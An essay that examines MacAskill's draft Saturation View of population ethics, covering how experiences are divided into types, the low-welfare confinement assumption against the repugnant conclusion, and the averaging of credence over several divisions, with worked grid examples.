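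An unheard hum doesn't create a new outcome on this principle, because nobody has a reason to prefer either version. But the principle doesn't identify types. It is rational to prefer a concert that gives someone 10 units of wellbeing to an otherwise identical one that gives 9, yet MacAskill puts both in the same type. Nobody has a reason to prefer either of an equally good massage and meal, yet they belong to different types. The difference in type matters only when we compare a world with two meals to a world with one of each. Preferring the second world is rational only if the massage adds variety worth having, and the principle was supposed to help us decide whether it does.

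MacAskill accepts that the answer depends on ethics. In Forethought's replies, experiences belong to different types when they are "meaningfully morally distinguishable", and the draft is meant to capture only "variety worth having". The 98 hums clearly fail this test. The test is harder to apply when the differences are less trivial, and people's judgements may also depend on how someone groups the options.

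One reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship, art and moral effort. If types are broad, this life covers nearly everything important, and copying it endlessly might be fine. If types are narrow, the world also needs the monk-like artist who makes only one kind of painting, and every other lopsided but excellent life. The reader worries that creating all of these lives would be collecting permutations for their own sake. Both the broad and narrow definitions exclude the hums, so agreeing about trivial cases doesn't settle how much variety a good world needs.

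### Barely good experiences

MacAskill relies most heavily on such judgements when he argues that the Saturation View avoids the repugnant conclusion. His argument needs an assumption called low-welfare confinement. Let ε be the highest wellbeing that counts as barely good. The assumption is that

sup{V(w) : 0 < u<sub>i</sub> ≤ ε for all i} < sup{V(w) : u<sub>i</sub> > ε for all i},

where w is a world, V(w) is its value, u<sub>i</sub> is the wellbeing of instance i, and sup is the lowest ceiling on the values of worlds of the given kind. In other words, worlds containing only barely good experiences have a lower ceiling than worlds containing only better ones.

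The assumption blocks the Mere Addition Paradox, an argument for the repugnant conclusion. The argument starts with a population of excellent lives. Making all these people better off and adding a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living seems no worse. Then making everyone equal while raising the average seems better. If the added group is large enough, even the higher average is so low that every life is now barely worth living.

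Forethought's draft applies this argument to the nine-cell grid. It starts with 10<sup>49</sup> experiences of each of the eight outer types, each with a wellbeing of 10, so the score is very close to the maximum of 9. Adding 10<sup>100</sup> experiences with a wellbeing of 0.001 brings it even closer. Making everyone equal would then leave only barely good experiences, which can exist only in the centre cell, so the score would fall below 1.

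The outcome would be different if barely good experiences could belong to the outer types and spread to neighbouring cells in the same way. With 3,000 of them in each corner, worth 0.001 each, the world would score 4.86, the same as with 3 units of excellent experience in each corner. With enough of them spread over all the outer types, the score could get arbitrarily close to 9. For every excellent world, there would then be a better one containing only barely good experiences.

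A commenter on Forethought's replies makes the same point about the full theory. Another calls the assumption that barely good experiences occupy a small area "kind of ad-hoc/contrived". The assumption is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's claim that wellbeing isn't part of an experience's type. If each type could occur at every level of wellbeing, barely good experiences could occur everywhere.

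The draft describes two ways the assumption could hold. Barely good experiences might occur only in a region that can't hold much value, with a reach that extends only slightly beyond it. Or they might occur throughout the space, but so sparsely and with so little reach that together they can cover only a limited part of it. The commenter who found the small area contrived thinks the second way is less contrived, but isn't sure by how much. The second way requires a limit on how densely such experiences can fill the space, which the draft assumes but doesn't derive.

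The commenter who guessed that the number of distinct experiences is around 2 to the power of the number of neurons raises another difficulty. For a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, that number has about 26 billion digits, which is more than enough for 10<sup>20</sup> lives that are barely worth living to all be distinct. The commenter thinks the Saturation View would rank those lives above 10<sup>7</sup> extremely good ones. This seems right, because the view is nearly linear at that scale. If each barely good life has a wellbeing of 0.001 and each extremely good life has a wellbeing of 10, the totals are 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup>.

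MacAskill can accept this ranking because he claims only that some excellent world is better than every barely good one. A vast number of barely good types does not by itself refute the assumption. The assumption limits the total value that barely good experiences can contribute, and any number of types can share that limited value.

Still, the assumption protects fewer excellent worlds from being outweighed than one might expect. If barely good experiences can achieve a share s of the highest possible value, enough of them will be better than any excellent world that achieves less than s. On the grid, s is one ninth. A single experience with a wellbeing of 1 in a corner scores 0.8, so slightly more than 4,000 experiences worth 0.001 each are better than it. In the full theory, ten billion excellent lives might achieve only one part in a hundred trillion of the highest possible value. Enough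 barely good lives would then be better, unless their total value were limited to an even smaller share.

### MacAskill's two defences

One of MacAskill's defences is that people may fit the sizes to their considered judgements, and these need not begin with the repugnant conclusion. A future that contains only barely good experiences has nothing truly wonderful in it, and he regards that alone as a terrible loss. Forethought's draft adds that Parfit's picture of such a world, in which people listen to Muzak and eat potatoes, is very uniform.

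This defence gives people a reason to hold the assumption, but it limits what the theory can explain. If the sizes already reflect the judgement that barely good lives can't add up to a great world, the theory can't explain why that judgement is correct. It can still show that the judgement is consistent with valuing variety and with a limit on reckless gambles. That is useful because the Mere Addition Paradox threatens consistency.

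To support its objection to maps fitted in this way, the Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if human knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will learn only tomorrow. The Institute also thinks that an answer about which lives are worth living has authority because it has survived objections and rival proposals, and that a formula replaces this process with the settled intuitions of one philosopher and a few collaborators.

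This criticism applies especially to low-welfare confinement, because it covers every barely good experience that any mind could have. But the criticism would also rule out much ordinary moral reasoning about the future. One reader asked whether the Institute opposed all top-down theorising, and the Institute's own essay accepts that some futures are much better than others. MacAskill also published the theory as a draft and replied to objections, which is part of the process the Institute recommends.

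In his other defence, which is meant to rely less on ethical judgement, MacAskill argues both that barely good wellbeing covers a tiny range and that some experiences have no barely good version. A bicycle ride can be as close to neutral as one likes, but he thinks that creative insight, appreciation of the sublime and orgasm cannot. He sees no reason to think that many types exist only in the barely good range. If he is right, better experiences can cover everything that barely good ones can, and more.

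This is the more independent of the two defences, but it depends on where one experience ends and another begins. Suppose somebody has a creative insight during a bad headache, and the combination is barely good. MacAskill would rather count this as two experiences, one wonderful and one painful. If the whole moment counts as one experience, it is a barely good version of creative insight, and there is probably a barely good version of the sublime as well.

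The problem is sharper for whole lives. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that lives with many ups and downs can contain every kind of joy and still be barely worth living on balance. Parfit called these rollercoaster lives. MacAskill could use his first defence and deny that even these lives have the relevant sort of variety, or he could apply the view to experiences and accept that enough rollercoaster lives would be better than a population of excellent ones. He leans towards counting experiences and doesn't find the result repugnant, but he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

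A rollercoaster world also does best when its pains are all of one type. On the grid, plentiful joys of every outer type can add almost 9, while pains of a single corner type subtract at most 4. The world can therefore score nearly 5, which is more than the 4.86 for a painless world with 3 units of joy in each corner. If the pains were as varied as the joys and almost as great, the score would be close to zero.

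### Averaging over several divisions

If no test settles the matter, a planner could spread their confidence over several divisions into types and maximise the average score. Suppose the planner gives equal credence to two lists, one with music and games and the other with music, chess and Go. If m units of resources go to music and g to games, split equally between chess and Go, the average score under the logarithm is

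V = log m + 1.5 log g − log 2,

apart from a constant for efficiency. Games then get 60% of the budget, compared with 50% on the short list and 66.7% on the longer one.

This average gives long lists too much influence, because they add more terms. If the planner has 99% credence in the short list and 1% in a list with 99 sorts of game, games still get 66%. Making the sizes of the types on each list add up to 1 fixes this. Games then get 50.5% in this example and 58.3% in the earlier one.

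When the lists disagree about sizes, averaging them is a sensible hedge. If games make up half of the total on one list and two thirds on the other, a planner who follows the wrong list gets only as much good from 100 units of resources as from about 94 units split ideally. Using the average, 58.3%, raises this to about 98.5 units, whichever list is correct. The benefit is larger when the lists disagree more. If the two figures are 10% and 90%, following the wrong list does as much good as 17 units split ideally, while an even split does as much as 69.

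However, the planner would have chosen the same compromise if games simply had a size of 7/12. The Saturation View has the same feature. Suppose several versions of it agree on distances, reach and the curve φ, but not on how much value each region can hold. If version k assigns these amounts with the measure ν<sub>k</sub> and has credence p<sub>k</sub>, then

∑ p<sub>k</sub> ∫ φ(I) dν<sub>k</sub> = ∫ φ(I) d(∑ p<sub>k</sub>ν<sub>k</sub>),

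where I is the intensity at each location. The average of the versions is therefore another version of the Saturation View, and its sizes are the average of theirs.

Those sizes depend on which divisions the planner considers. If somebody proposes a third list, with music, chess, Go and poker, and the planner gives all three lists equal credence, the share for games rises from 58.3% to 63.9%. An advocate of games could keep adding lists, just as an optimizer could keep adding types to a single list. The planner needs a basis for their credences other than treating every proposed list equally, and the tests for types were supposed to provide one.

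Lists that cut across each other can also reduce variety. Suppose one list divides goods into music and games, the other divides them into calm and exciting, and the planner splits their credence equally between the lists. Equal amounts of calm music and exciting games are balanced on both lists. If these take slightly fewer resources to produce than exciting music and calm games, the best world contains only calm music and exciting games.

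Averaging works better on the humming music, where people can be confident for reasons unrelated to the number of lists. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that the 98 hums are trivial, and gives 1% credence to a list that counts each hum as a type of the same size as games. Games then get 49.5% of the budget, instead of the 1% they would get if the planner were certain of the longer list. The planner would still produce all 98 hums in nearly equal amounts, because they are almost as good as ordinary music, but their resources would come almost entirely from music's half of the budget.
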